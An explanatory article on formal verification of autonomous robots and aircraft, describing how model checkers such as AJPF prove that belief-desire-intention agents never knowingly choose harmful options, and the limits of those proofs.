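# What formal verification of autonomous systems can guarantee about intent and harm

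## What is being verified, and what does a proof show?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to establish that a system meets a requirement written in logic. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and aircraft software. More recently, computer scientists have applied it to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that decide for themselves what to do and when, such as inspection robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft. One line of this work aims to prove that the part of the system that makes decisions never chooses an option it believes to be harmful, but such a proof does not rule out harm.

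A robot searching a collapsed building for survivors after an earthquake might miss someone buried in one corner because of a bad sensor, record the area as empty, and leave. A robot with a better sensor might detect the person, record in its memory that someone is there, and still leave without alerting anyone. The survivor is no better off, but only the decision-making program, not a bad sensor, can explain why the second robot left.

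In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) do not regard a robot that misses a buried survivor as incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. A family waiting outside the building would probably not accept that standard, but a proof can answer whether the robot met it.

A decision guarantee is a proof about what a system chooses, given what it believes. For the searching robot, one such guarantee is that whenever it believes it has found a human, it goes on to message a team-mate that lifts rubble. This rules out the robot that believes it has found a human but drives off without messaging, though not the robot whose bad sensor kept it from forming that belief.

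An outcome guarantee is a proof about what happens in the world, given stated assumptions about it. For example, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) proved in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that a robot searching a grid of nine squares will eventually find the human. The proof assumes that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two share a square, that it believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there, and that the human stays still. If the human can move, the proof fails, because the human might go from an unsearched square into one the robot has already left.

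Fisher and colleagues concentrate on decisions partly because nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will bring about. What people want from a robot also matters. *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, 2019) divided trustworthiness into reliability, which is whether the robot works predictably, and "beneficiality", which is whether it is trying to help people and not to harm them. Guarantees about a robot's decisions are relevant to its beneficiality.

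### The part that decides

This all assumes that an identifiable part of the machine makes the decisions. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher give the example of a legged robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand, shortening its steps on the ice and lifting its feet higher on the sand. They call this continuous response to the ground adaptation, and would call the robot autonomous only if it could also turn aside to look at something of interest. Engineers ask what ordinary software does and when, but for a machine that can turn aside, they also need to ask why it chose to.

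Fisher and colleagues describe an architecture with three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, including sensors, motors and propulsion. The middle layer is continuous control, software such as feedback controllers and neural networks that makes constant fine adjustments. The top layer, which they call the agent, is a separate component that makes high-level choices. In an unmanned aircraft, the layers are the airframe, the autopilot and a program that picks the destination. The autopilot flies to that destination, and the agent steps in again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens, such as a fault.

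Each layer suits a different kind of analysis. Engineers test the hardware in real environments. They analyse the control layer mathematically and test it in simulation. They formally verify the agent, which is feasible because it rarely handles exact measurements. A satellite's control software may work with a fuel pressure of 65.3, but the agent receives an entry such as "a thruster is broken", which is either present or absent. This makes the number of situations to examine finite, though it can still be large.

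It is uncertain how many real systems use this design. Fisher, interviewed by Muehlhauser in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, had only anecdotal information, mostly because companies do not publish how their products work inside. But from talking to aerospace and automotive engineers, Fisher thought the design was spreading. Fisher also conceded that proof methods scale badly as an agent's rules multiply, even if the rules stay readable, so the intention is to keep the agent small. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes the same division for robots in nuclear plants and confines neural networks to narrower jobs such as classifying images. If a neural network also makes a system's high-level choices, there is no separate component of this kind to check.

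### Searching every run

A specification is a requirement, written in logic, that engineers check a system against. Verification in the broad sense is any check of a product against its specification, and testing is the most familiar kind. Dennis and Fisher use "validation" for the separate question of whether the specification captures what people need. A tester runs the system in some chosen situations and observes what it does. If nothing goes wrong in a thousand runs, the tester knows the system worked in those runs and has some reason to hope it will work in others, whereas formal verification also covers the runs the tester didn't try.

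The older way to verify a system was to write a proof by hand, which was slow. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis with a colleague in France, independently proposed an automatic alternative called model checking. As *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes it, the engineer supplies a specification and a model of the system, made up of its possible states and the permitted steps between them. The model checker then explores all the states. If the specification holds on every run, the checker reports that it is true. If not, most checkers return a counterexample, which is a run that violates the specification. Some engineers use model checkers only to find these counterexamples.

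The main obstacle is the number of states. A system of *n* components running side by side, each with *m* states, may have *mⁿ* states, so ten components with ten states each can have ten billion. Engineers cope largely by abstraction, checking a simpler system in place of the real one. If the simpler system can do everything the real one can, then a requirement that holds on every run of the simpler system also holds on every run of the real one. The simpler system may also do things the real one cannot, in which case the checker can raise a false alarm.

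In one variant, the checker works through the runs of the program itself rather than those of a separately built model. Dennis and colleagues prefer this for agents, although it is much slower, because it verifies the same program that is installed. The check still has to represent the world outside the program in some simplified form.

### Always and eventually

Requirements on a moving machine concern time, and two symbols for time are enough for most purposes. The box, □, means "always", or "at every moment from now on". The formula □¬collision, where ¬ means "not", means that the robot never collides with anything. The diamond, ◇, means "eventually", or "at some moment from now on", so ◇found means that the robot eventually finds the survivor. Clarke and colleagues call requirements like □¬collision safety properties (nothing bad happens) and requirements like ◇found liveness properties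 (something good happens).

The two operators can be combined: □(found ⇒ ◇reported) means that whenever the robot finds someone, it eventually reports it. The diamond sets no deadline, so a robot that reports a survivor a week later satisfies the formula just as well as one that reports within a second.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The agent in the top layer is usually a BDI agent, a decision-making program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The words come from the philosophy and psychology of human action, but in the program they name stored data. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, derived the need for all three from the case of a system managing aircraft arrivals at an airport. Such a system cannot sense everything at once, so it needs beliefs, a record of how things probably stand. A belief may be just a variable or a database entry. Rao and Georgeff avoid the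 word "knowledge" because beliefs rest on assumptions that sometimes fail, for instance about the accuracy of sensors. The system also needs desires, a record of its objectives, which may conflict, as when two aircraft need the same slot.

The third item, the intention, is the course of action the program has currently chosen. It is needed because the wind can change while the system is still working out the best landing order. A program that recalculates everything at every step may never act, and one that never reconsiders will carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. Storing the intention lets the program keep to its plan and reconsider only when something significant changes.

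A programmer tells a BDI agent how to behave by writing plans. Here is one from the search robot that Dennis and colleagues programmed in Gwendolen, a language for agents of this type:

```
+found : { B at(X,Y) } <- send(lifter, B human(X,Y)),
                          +sent(lifter, human(X,Y))
```

The part before the colon is the trigger. The plus sign marks an addition, so this plan becomes relevant when the agent acquires the belief "found". The part in curly brackets is the guard, a condition on the agent's beliefs. Here, the agent must believe that it is at some position X,Y. The part after the arrow is the body, the list of things to do. The agent sends the lifting robot a message that there is a human at that position, then records in its own beliefs that it has sent the message.

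To state requirements on such an agent, Dennis and colleagues supplement the temporal operators with others that refer to the agent's stored data and actions. The four most important have exact definitions.

| Operator | Reading | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| B *f* | the agent believes *f* | *f* follows from the agent's stored beliefs | B found |
| G *f* | the agent has the goal *f* | *f* is in its set of goals | G leave |
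| I *f* | the agent intends *f* | *f* is in its set of goals and it has selected a plan that can achieve *f* | I free(human) |
| A *f* | the agent does *f* | the last action to change the environment was *f*, by this agent | A lift(rubble) |

Under this definition, an intention is a goal plus a chosen plan. A model checker can inspect a system's intentions at any point in a run, which nobody can do with a person's.

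With these operators, the two kinds of guarantee have different formulas. The traditional safety property is □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, which they put into English as the agent never believing that something bad happens. The formula is more demanding than the English because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with a broken sensor and no beliefs never believes that something bad is happening, so it satisfies the English version but not the formula.

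Fisher and colleagues also give a formula that brings in intention:

B(*φ* ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬I*φ*

Under this formula, an agent never intends *φ* if it believes that achieving *φ* will eventually lead to something bad. This is about as direct a statement of "never knowingly chooses harm" as logic allows. The language that Dennis and colleagues define for their model checker cannot express the formula, because it permits only a single simple fact after the belief operator B, and the formula has a whole conditional about the future there. The programmer therefore has to name the danger, for example "unsafe", and write the agent so that it acquires that belief at the right time.

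### How far a proof reaches

A proof holds only of the thing modelled, for the property written, under the assumptions made. A recent case shows how much turns on each of these. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a safety supervisor for a small wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The requirement was that when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. The supervisor is a BDI agent with a single plan: on acquiring the belief "too close", issue the stop command and add the belief "stopped". The property they proved is

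□(B too_close ⇒ ◇B stopped)

or, in words, whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

The verified property differs from the requirement. It uses "eventually" instead of "immediately" because the model checker cannot express explicit timing. It also refers to a belief about an obstacle and a belief about having stopped, rather than to the obstacle and the stop themselves. The plan adds the belief about having stopped straight after issuing the command, so the same proof would go through even if the command never reached the wheels.

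Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing deadline. In a separate proof, they showed that the software relaying commands to the motors sends a speed of zero whenever it has received a stop request. That proof covers a version of the software rewritten in a language designed for verification, but the robot runs a Python version. Clarke and colleagues ask that a model be faithful, meaning that whatever is proved about it also holds for the real system. Here that depends on someone having copied the logic correctly. The evidence that the wheels do stop comes from tests in simulation and in a laboratory, where Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into the robot's path and it stopped every time. They also point out that a robot that has stopped beside a hazard is not necessarily safe.

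Even a faithful model is of limited help if the property leaves something out. For the rescue robot, Dennis and colleagues verified that if it believes it can leave the area, then it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

where ∨ means "or". This sounds like what one would want from a rescue robot. But the robot that detects a survivor and drives off in silence satisfies it, since that robot does believe it has found someone. Ruling it out takes the further requirement that a robot that believes it has found a human goes on to send the message, which Dennis and colleagues also state. No model checker would have pointed out the omission, because it checks only the formulas it receives, and Clarke and colleagues report no consensus on what it would even mean for a set of requirements to be complete.

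## How is it proved that a system never knowingly chooses harm?

In a later paper that shares the title *Verifying autonomous systems* with the 2013 article, Dennis describes a robot whose decision-making program has only two plans. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows the path if it believes there is a path. The requirement is that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The program can receive two pieces of information, "obstacle" and "path", and each is either present or absent, so there are four cases to examine. The requirement can fail only when the robot detects both, because both plans then apply and the outcome depends on which has priority. If the programmer ranked path-following higher, the robot keeps following the path despite believing there is an obstacle. Dennis reports that the method typically finds mistakes like this, where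 the programmer got the priorities wrong for several events happening at once.

Proofs about larger agents go through the cases in the same way, but there are far more of them and they unfold over time.

### Supplying every combination

Fisher and colleagues proposed a verification procedure that Dennis and colleagues worked out in detail. The engineer begins by listing every perception that can reach the agent from outside. For a satellite, the list includes "thruster x is broken" and "close to the middle position". Dennis and colleagues could take this list from the code of the component that turns measurements into perceptions.

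The engineer then writes an environment model, a small Java program that stands in for the outside world. Whenever the agent requests its perceptions, the model supplies a random selection from the list. The model contains no physics, so after a robot commands its wheels to stop, it may next receive the perception that the obstacle is still there or that it has vanished.

Finally, the engineer runs the agent and the environment model together inside AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for BDI agents that extends an open-source checker for ordinary Java programs. At each random choice, AJPF tries one option, then backtracks to try the others. It looks for a run that violates the requirement and returns any it finds as a counterexample. If the search ends without finding one, the requirement holds for every sequence of perceptions that the environment model can produce.

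The number of sequences grows quickly. With *n* perceptions that are each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible selections each time the agent polls its sensors. Ten perceptions give 1,024 selections for one poll, more than a million sequences over two polls, and more than a billion over three. The search can still finish because AJPF does not explore again from a state it has already reached.

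Dennis and colleagues also assume that the satellite's agent reasons instantaneously, so its perceptions change only when it acts. The proof therefore does not cover a thruster that breaks while the agent is choosing a plan.

In other respects the environment model is broader than reality, since it includes combinations that should never occur. One agent that Dennis and colleagues checked is a car's cruise control. Its four possible perceptions are that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. AJPF tried all 16 combinations, including those where the driver presses both pedals at once. A requirement that holds for all 16 also holds for the ones that can occur, so the extra cases do not weaken the proof, though they lengthen the search and can cause false alarms. Some of them may even occur in practice, because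 a faulty sensor could report that both pedals are pressed.

An engineer can shorten the search by assuming that some inputs never occur. In the later paper, Dennis reports a check on the cruise control that took 32 minutes and covered 4,906 states. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe reduced this to 8 minutes and 1,677 states. The proof then applies only while the driver behaves as assumed, so the engineers used the same assumptions to generate a monitor, a program that watches the real inputs and signals when they break an assumption. To test it, they removed the agent's ability to overrule a driver who accelerates dangerously. The altered agent passed the check only when the inputs were restricted. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will, the monitor raised the alarm. Engineers must decide separately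 how the car should respond to an alarm, and Dennis mentions handing control to a person or entering a fail-safe mode.

### How the checker looks up a belief

AJPF looks up an agent's beliefs directly rather than inferring them from its behaviour. Dennis, Fisher and Webster describe the process in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*. Before the search starts, AJPF extracts the elementary claims from the requirement, such as "the agent believes it has reached its destination". After each step of the agent's program, it finds the Java object that represents the agent and checks whether the agent's belief set contains reached(destination). It then labels the current state "true" or "false" for that claim. The rest of the search, which handles "always" and "eventually", uses only these labels.

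Intentions are more complicated than goals because the agent must also have selected a plan. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a cleaning robot. The program stores the robot's intention to clean as a stack of rows. The top row is an instruction to adopt the goal of going to room 1 if the robot believes room 1 is dirty, and the row below is an instruction to vacuum it. When the robot adopts the goal, a new row marked "no plan yet" appears on top. G goto(room1) is then true because the robot has the goal, but I goto(room1) is false because it has not selected a plan. I goto(room1) becomes true once the robot selects one, which might start with going to the stairs if the room is upstairs.

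AJPF generally makes these checks at the end of each full turn of the agent's reasoning cycle, in which the agent takes in perceptions, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out a step. The checks would therefore miss a belief that the agent acquired and dropped within one turn.

AJPF runs the agent's own program, so there is no separate model that might differ from it. This is an advantage only if the robot runs the program in the same way. An agent program needs an interpreter, which is another program that carries out its instructions. Gwendolen, the language of the search robot, has an interpreter built for AJPF. Some other agent languages have a standard interpreter, which is often faster, and a second one that researchers wrote for AJPF. Dennis and colleagues describe an AJPF interpreter for the language GOAL. It changes how the language represents what an agent can do, and they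 had not proved that the two interpreters behave identically.

### Putting the rule into a form the checker accepts

AJPF cannot check the rule against knowingly choosing harm, B(*φ* ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬I*φ*, as written, because its specification language, as Dennis and colleagues define it, allows only a plain fact after the belief operator B. The language also excludes □B¬bad, because it allows negation only outside the operator. It does accept □¬B bad, which means that the agent never believes that something bad is happening.

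Moving the negation changes the meaning:

| What the agent believes | B¬bad | ¬B bad |
|---|---|---|
| That nothing bad is happening | true | true |
| Nothing either way | false | true |
| That something bad is happening | false | false |

The middle row shows that □¬B bad (the agent never believes "bad") is the weaker requirement, provided that the agent's beliefs are consistent. Dennis, Fisher and Webster checked this requirement on a program that leads a formation of satellites. A program that could never acquire the belief "bad" would also have passed.

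A programmer can recover the stronger requirement by giving the good state a name. For the cruise control, Dennis and colleagues proved

□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

which means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. Here a missing belief counts against acting: an agent with no opinion about safety may not accelerate. They also proved, for a version that can overtake, that the car changes lane in either direction only if it believes that doing so is safe.

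Of all the case studies, the cruise control comes closest to a proof that a machine never knowingly takes a dangerous option. The agent may accelerate to reach the speed limit or in response to the driver's pedal. Verification with AJPF showed that in both cases it accelerates only if it believes that doing so is safe. The proof assumes that another component has correctly calculated whether accelerating is safe.

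### From belief to fact

For the search robot, Dennis and colleagues also went one step further, from what the robot believes to what happens. They first had AJPF check that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes that it has visited every square. The specification language has no word for "every", so the formula lists all nine squares:

□¬B human ⇒ (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

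where ∧ means "and". This concerns only beliefs. To conclude that the robot really finds the human, they added the assumptions that AJPF did not check: accurate sensors, accurate beliefs about position and a human who stays still.

The rest of the proof is ordinary deduction. Suppose that the robot never believes it sees a human. Then, by the formula that AJPF checked, it will at some point believe that it is in the human's square. Its beliefs about its position are correct, so it is in that square with the human, who has not moved. Its sensors are also correct, so it believes it sees a human, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore the robot at some point believes it sees a human, and because its sensors are correct, the human is there.

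The robot's program shows how much the proof depends on the assumptions. When the robot moves, it adds the belief that it is in the new square just before it gives the order to go there. AJPF would therefore find the same beliefs even if the robot were unable to move.

Even a proof about the beliefs of the robot that lifts rubble needs an assumption. The robot keeps lifting until its sensors report that the rubble is clear, and nobody can prove that they ever will. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved that a message from the searcher eventually leads the lifter to believe that the human is free, provided that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. They checked each robot separately and assumed that messages between them arrive, which took less computation than searching through the joint behaviour of both.

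### Bugs in a satellite

The satellite was a more realistic test because its programmers had not written the software with verification in mind. The satellite has to take up a position in a formation in low Earth orbit, where it is within sight of any one ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time. It has thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines, and the agent can switch lines if one ruptures.

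The engineers had already tested the program in simulation, with a "gremlin" agent that inserted hardware failures, and on a physical test rig, where they could push the satellites off course by hand. Dennis and colleagues then ran AJPF and found situations for which the agent had no suitable plan. In one, the agent had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it received a report that another thruster had broken. In another, it received a report that a thruster it had repaired was broken again. The programmers added plans for these cases.

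Fisher and colleagues describe another bug, in which a satellite ordered to a new position while still returning to its path could try to reach two places at once. The engineers discovered this when they failed to prove that the satellite would always eventually get back on its path. Such failures are a strong practical argument for the method, because a counterexample is useful even to someone who doubts that a completed proof shows much about the real satellite.

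The properties that held are modest. Nobody could prove that the satellite always believes it is on its path, because something might knock it off. AJPF did verify that if the satellite notices it has left the path, it forms the intention to return. When the engineers allowed for thruster faults that the agent could not repair, they could still prove that eventually the agent either always believes it is on its path or has told ground control about a problem.

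### Three Rules of the Air

Regulators expect an unmanned aircraft to be equivalent to one with a pilot. Equivalence to a human is hard to define, so Fisher and colleagues started from documents that describe how a good pilot behaves. They took three of the United Kingdom's Rules of the Air, wrote an agent to fly the aircraft, and translated each rule into a formula about the agent's beliefs.

| Rule, in brief | Formula that AJPF verified |
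|---|---|
| When two aircraft approach head-on and may collide, each turns right | □(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)) |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right)) |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven) |

The translation changes the rules somewhat. The head-on rule requires a pilot to turn, but the formula requires the agent to believe that its direction is to the right at the same moment that it believes something is approaching. A program can update an entry in its memory that fast, even though no aircraft can turn so quickly.

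The rules for head-on approaches and for aerodromes can also conflict. Suppose the agent believed it was making a routine turn near an aerodrome, without special instructions, and also believed another aircraft was approaching head-on. The head-on formula would require it to believe that its direction was to the right, and the aerodrome formula would forbid this. Both formulas hold for this agent, so it never has all of those beliefs at once. Fisher and colleagues note that verification can expose inconsistencies in the rules. Someone then has to decide which rule takes priority, which is harder when every option does some harm.

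### The comparison with a pilot

Fisher and colleagues verify choices instead of outcomes partly because they lack a precise model of the world, and partly because they want to judge an agent roughly as people judge one another. We regard someone as behaving safely if they considered all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could see, even if it turned out badly. We also care whether a person caused danger accidentally or knowingly. Engineers can check which of these an agent did, though that may not settle the question of intent.

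Fisher and colleagues apply this to certification, in which a developer persuades an authority that a system meets its safety requirements. When an authority certifies an aircraft with a pilot, it usually assumes that the pilot, given the right information and abilities, will act to keep the aircraft safe. It rarely examines the pilot's intentions. An agent's intentions can be inspected, so the developer of an autonomous aircraft could offer a proof in place of that assumption.

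I think this argument succeeds on its own narrow point.

The agent still lacks some of what a pilot contributes, because it can respond only to perceptions that its programmers listed, and three formulas cover only a very small part of the Rules of the Air. Fisher and colleagues distinguish whether a system chooses correctly, given its beliefs, from how accurate those beliefs are, and their proofs address only the choices.

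### How long a proof takes

Dennis and colleagues published running times for the satellite checks, which they ran on a laptop in the early 2010s:

| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite reaches its position, no failures | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, but thruster x can break and the agent can repair it | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| One satellite reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken; all three can break | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
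| The leader of four satellites moves them from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

These state counts are tiny by the standards of model checking, and the run times are long. When Dennis and colleagues tried to include repairs to all three thrusters, the formula became too large for AJPF to process in a reasonable time, so they proved the result for thruster x alone. In their 2011 tests, the number of states grew exponentially as they added agents to a simulated auction, and AJPF took nine hours to check a pair of rubbish-collecting robots. Spin, a well-established general model checker, had taken 65 seconds on an earlier translation of the same example into its input language.

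AJPF is slow mainly because it has to execute a large amount of Java code to get from one state to the next. Dennis, Fisher and Webster therefore tried using AJPF only to generate the states and Spin to check them. On the simplest of six requirements, the combination took 5 minutes 19 seconds, only two seconds of which were spent in Spin, while AJPF alone took 5 minutes 25 seconds. On the most complicated requirement, AJPF alone crashed, while the combination finished in about nine minutes. Generating the states once and then checking many requirements against them would save more time.

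In the 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher said that verifying very large agents would probably be infeasible. Fisher hoped that high-level rules could replace a much larger number of low-level parts, so that an agent might need 1,000 rules, or even 100, where another design had 100,000 nodes. Separate modules would do the detailed planning, and the agent would only choose among their plans.

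### Adding probability

All of these proofs treat a perception as either possible or impossible. A radar that misses one aircraft in a million and a radar that misses every second one produce the same set of runs, so AJPF gives the same result for both. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove statements that include probabilities. In their example, the sensors and the actions are each 98% reliable, and the proof would show that in 97% of cases the agent never believes that it is in a bad state.

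Dennis, Fisher and Webster took a first step by letting programmers attach probabilities to the random choices in the environment model. AJPF still explores every branch, but it labels each one with its probability and passes the result to PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance. They tried this on an unmanned aircraft with a radar that works 90% of the time and an agent that takes evasive action whenever it believes a collision is coming. PRISM calculated a 90% probability that the aircraft would take evasive action when a collision was possible. The other 10% was due to radar failures, since the agent responded to every threat it believed in.

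They then added take-off procedures, an air traffic controller and a navigation manager that sometimes told the aircraft to land or change heading. The probability of evasive action fell to 30%, because the aircraft often did one of these instead. This is the probability of one particular manoeuvre, not of avoiding a collision, since landing may also take an aircraft out of danger.

Fisher told Muehlhauser in 2014 that the group could verify an agent's reasoning or probabilities separately, and was still working on combining them. One requirement the group wanted to verify was that, when someone asks a robot a question, there is at least an 80% probability that the robot believes it has received the request and then intends to reply within 30 seconds. This requirement combines probability, time, belief and intention, and Fisher said researchers had not yet studied such combinations of logics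 in much detail.

Later researchers made progress on the probabilities. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) presents a system that automatically translates a description of an agent into the input language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Engineers can check the resulting model before deployment. The agent can also query it while running to compare the likely consequences of its options, which makes the model checker part of the decision-making it was meant to check.

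Archibald, Calder and colleagues at the University of Glasgow have added probability to the agent language CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation). In *Probabilistic BDI Agents*, they point out that most verification of BDI agents checks only whether an agent completes an intention, and they calculate the probability that it does. *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents* covers agents that select their plans and intentions with set probabilities, and actions that fail because of faulty hardware.

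A hand-written rule for selecting an agent's plans may not be the best one. In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues don't fix a selection rule in advance. They represent the agent as a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions and the probability of each next state after each action. They can then calculate the probability that a mission succeeds and the strategy that makes success most likely.

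These calculations show how likely an agent is to succeed, given the probabilities in the model. Fisher and colleagues had hoped for a probabilistic version of the rule against knowingly choosing harm. Under that version, an agent would never choose a course of action that it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options, and the proof would also account for how bad each outcome would be. Such an agent needs degrees of belief, but a belief in a Gwendolen program is either present or absent.

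In *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, Liu and Lakemeyer (2022) study a different type of program that comes closer to this. Any action or sensor reading may be unreliable, and what the program does next depends on tests of the agent's uncertain beliefs. They provide a logic for stating requirements on these programs and examine when verification is decidable, meaning that some algorithm is sure to give an answer.

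### The current tools

AJPF and Gwendolen, both part of a freely available package called MCAPL, remain in use. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend them for robots in hazardous places. One advantage they cite is that AJPF runs entirely before the robot is deployed, so it does not slow the robot down. They also suggest translating the verified formulas into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether these are the right requirements.

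AJPF still cannot express deadlines. Dennis describes how researchers worked around this for a convoy of vehicles on a motorway, where a car must not take too long to join. They used AJPF to check the full agent program without timing, and another model checker, UPPAAL, to check the timing with a simplified version of the agent. They then proved that they could combine the two sets of results.

Other groups have built checkers for their own agent languages. *CAN-Verify* (Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani, 2025) presents a tool that finds errors in the text of a CAN program, runs the program and model-checks it. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) covers another language. The Glasgow group has also worked on models of the environment. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues observe that most approaches examine an agent in only some of the environments it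 could meet, and they set out to check whether it behaves as required in all circumstances.

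## What can be proved when every option does harm?

The rule against knowingly choosing harm forbids an agent from intending any plan that it believes will lead to something bad. If the agent believes this of every plan, the rule forbids them all. The agent can still satisfy the rule by intending nothing, because the formula restricts only intentions. But an unmanned aircraft that does nothing when its brakes fail keeps rolling down the runway and may hit another aircraft crossing ahead.

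Robots with a separate ethical supervisor have the same problem. In early designs, the supervisor was a layer of software that could veto actions the rest of the robot proposed. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that a veto is not enough, because a robot can also do wrong by failing to act. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

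### Ranking the harms

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) proposes letting an agent violate an ethical principle when every alternative is worse. The agent controlling the paper's aircraft normally follows plans its programmers have already checked. It reasons about ethics only when it has no plan for its goal or its plans have failed. It then requests new plans from a separate route planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it risks violating.

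The agent chooses among these plans using an ethical policy, which is a ranked list of concerns. The list depends on the phase of flight, since moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Each concern is ranked by a whole number, and a higher number means violating it is worse.

Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that plans p₁ and p₂ violate. Then p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if either of these conditions holds:

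1. S₂ contains a concern with a higher rank than every concern in S₁.
2. At some rank *i*, S₁ contains fewer concerns than S₂, and each concern in S₁ ranked above *i* pairs off with one of the same rank in S₂.

The agent compares the worst harm each plan risks, and considers lesser harms only to break a tie. If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they are equally ethical. (As printed, the first condition compares S₂ with itself, which must be a misprint.)

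In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the right-hand side. The planner returns three plans:

| Plan | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging the aircraft itself; hitting the runway lights | 1, 2 |
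| Turn right | Damaging the aircraft itself; hitting a person | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | Hitting the manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left because every other plan risks something worse than anything turning left would risk. Going straight ranks last, even though it violates only one concern and each of the other plans violates two.

Another scenario requires the second condition. An aircraft low on fuel can land in a field with power lines, in a field with people, or on an empty public road. The field with people is the worst choice because people have the highest rank. The other two landings both risk damaging critical infrastructure (rank 4), but the field with power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3), so the agent lands on the road.

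In the brake example, continuing straight on is the closest thing to inaction, and the agent judges it like any other plan. Dennis and Fisher (2024) make this explicit in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, where they define an ethical principle as one that it is unethical to "allow or cause" a violation of. This definition is also a moral position, since many people think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that people disagree about trolley problems, in which someone must choose between letting five people die and acting in a way that kills one.

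### Proving that the agent follows the ranking

Dennis and colleagues used the model checker AJPF on a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent has already turned right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder is still coming. The agent can turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2), or return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). It can also make an emergency landing, which risks hitting an aircraft, hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaking a rule about flying below 500 feet (rank 2).

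In the environment model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so any plan could succeed or fail. AJPF verified one formula for each of the four concerns. The formula for collisions with aircraft is, in simplified notation,

□(B concern(aircraft) ⇒ B others_violate(aircraft))

This means whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, it believes every untried plan does too. The formulas for less serious concerns allow the untried plans to violate any concern at least as serious as the one the chosen plan violates. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

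These four formulas do not test how the agent breaks ties. The emergency landing and returning to base both risk hitting an aircraft, so an agent that preferred the landing would satisfy all four formulas, even though the ordering rule favours returning to base. Dennis and colleagues note that more formulas of this kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) describes two other checks on the aircraft. In the first, AJPF assigned every combination of violated concerns to unnamed plans and confirmed that the agent always chose the least unethical plan. In the second, the plans and their consequences were fixed, but AJPF varied which plans were available. The aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field to land in.

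*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof is also limited by which plans are available, because the agent compares only the plans it receives. In the 2013 scenarios, the programmers wrote those plans in advance. If a planner overlooked a harmless escape route, the agent would choose the least bad of the remaining plans and the proof would still hold.

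### A robot that simulates its choices

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studied a robot that Winfield's group had built with a "consequence engine", a component that simulates each available action before the robot chooses one. In the group's experiments, small robots standing in for humans moved towards a hole, and the ethical robot could divert them by getting in their way. It succeeded every time with one "human". With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

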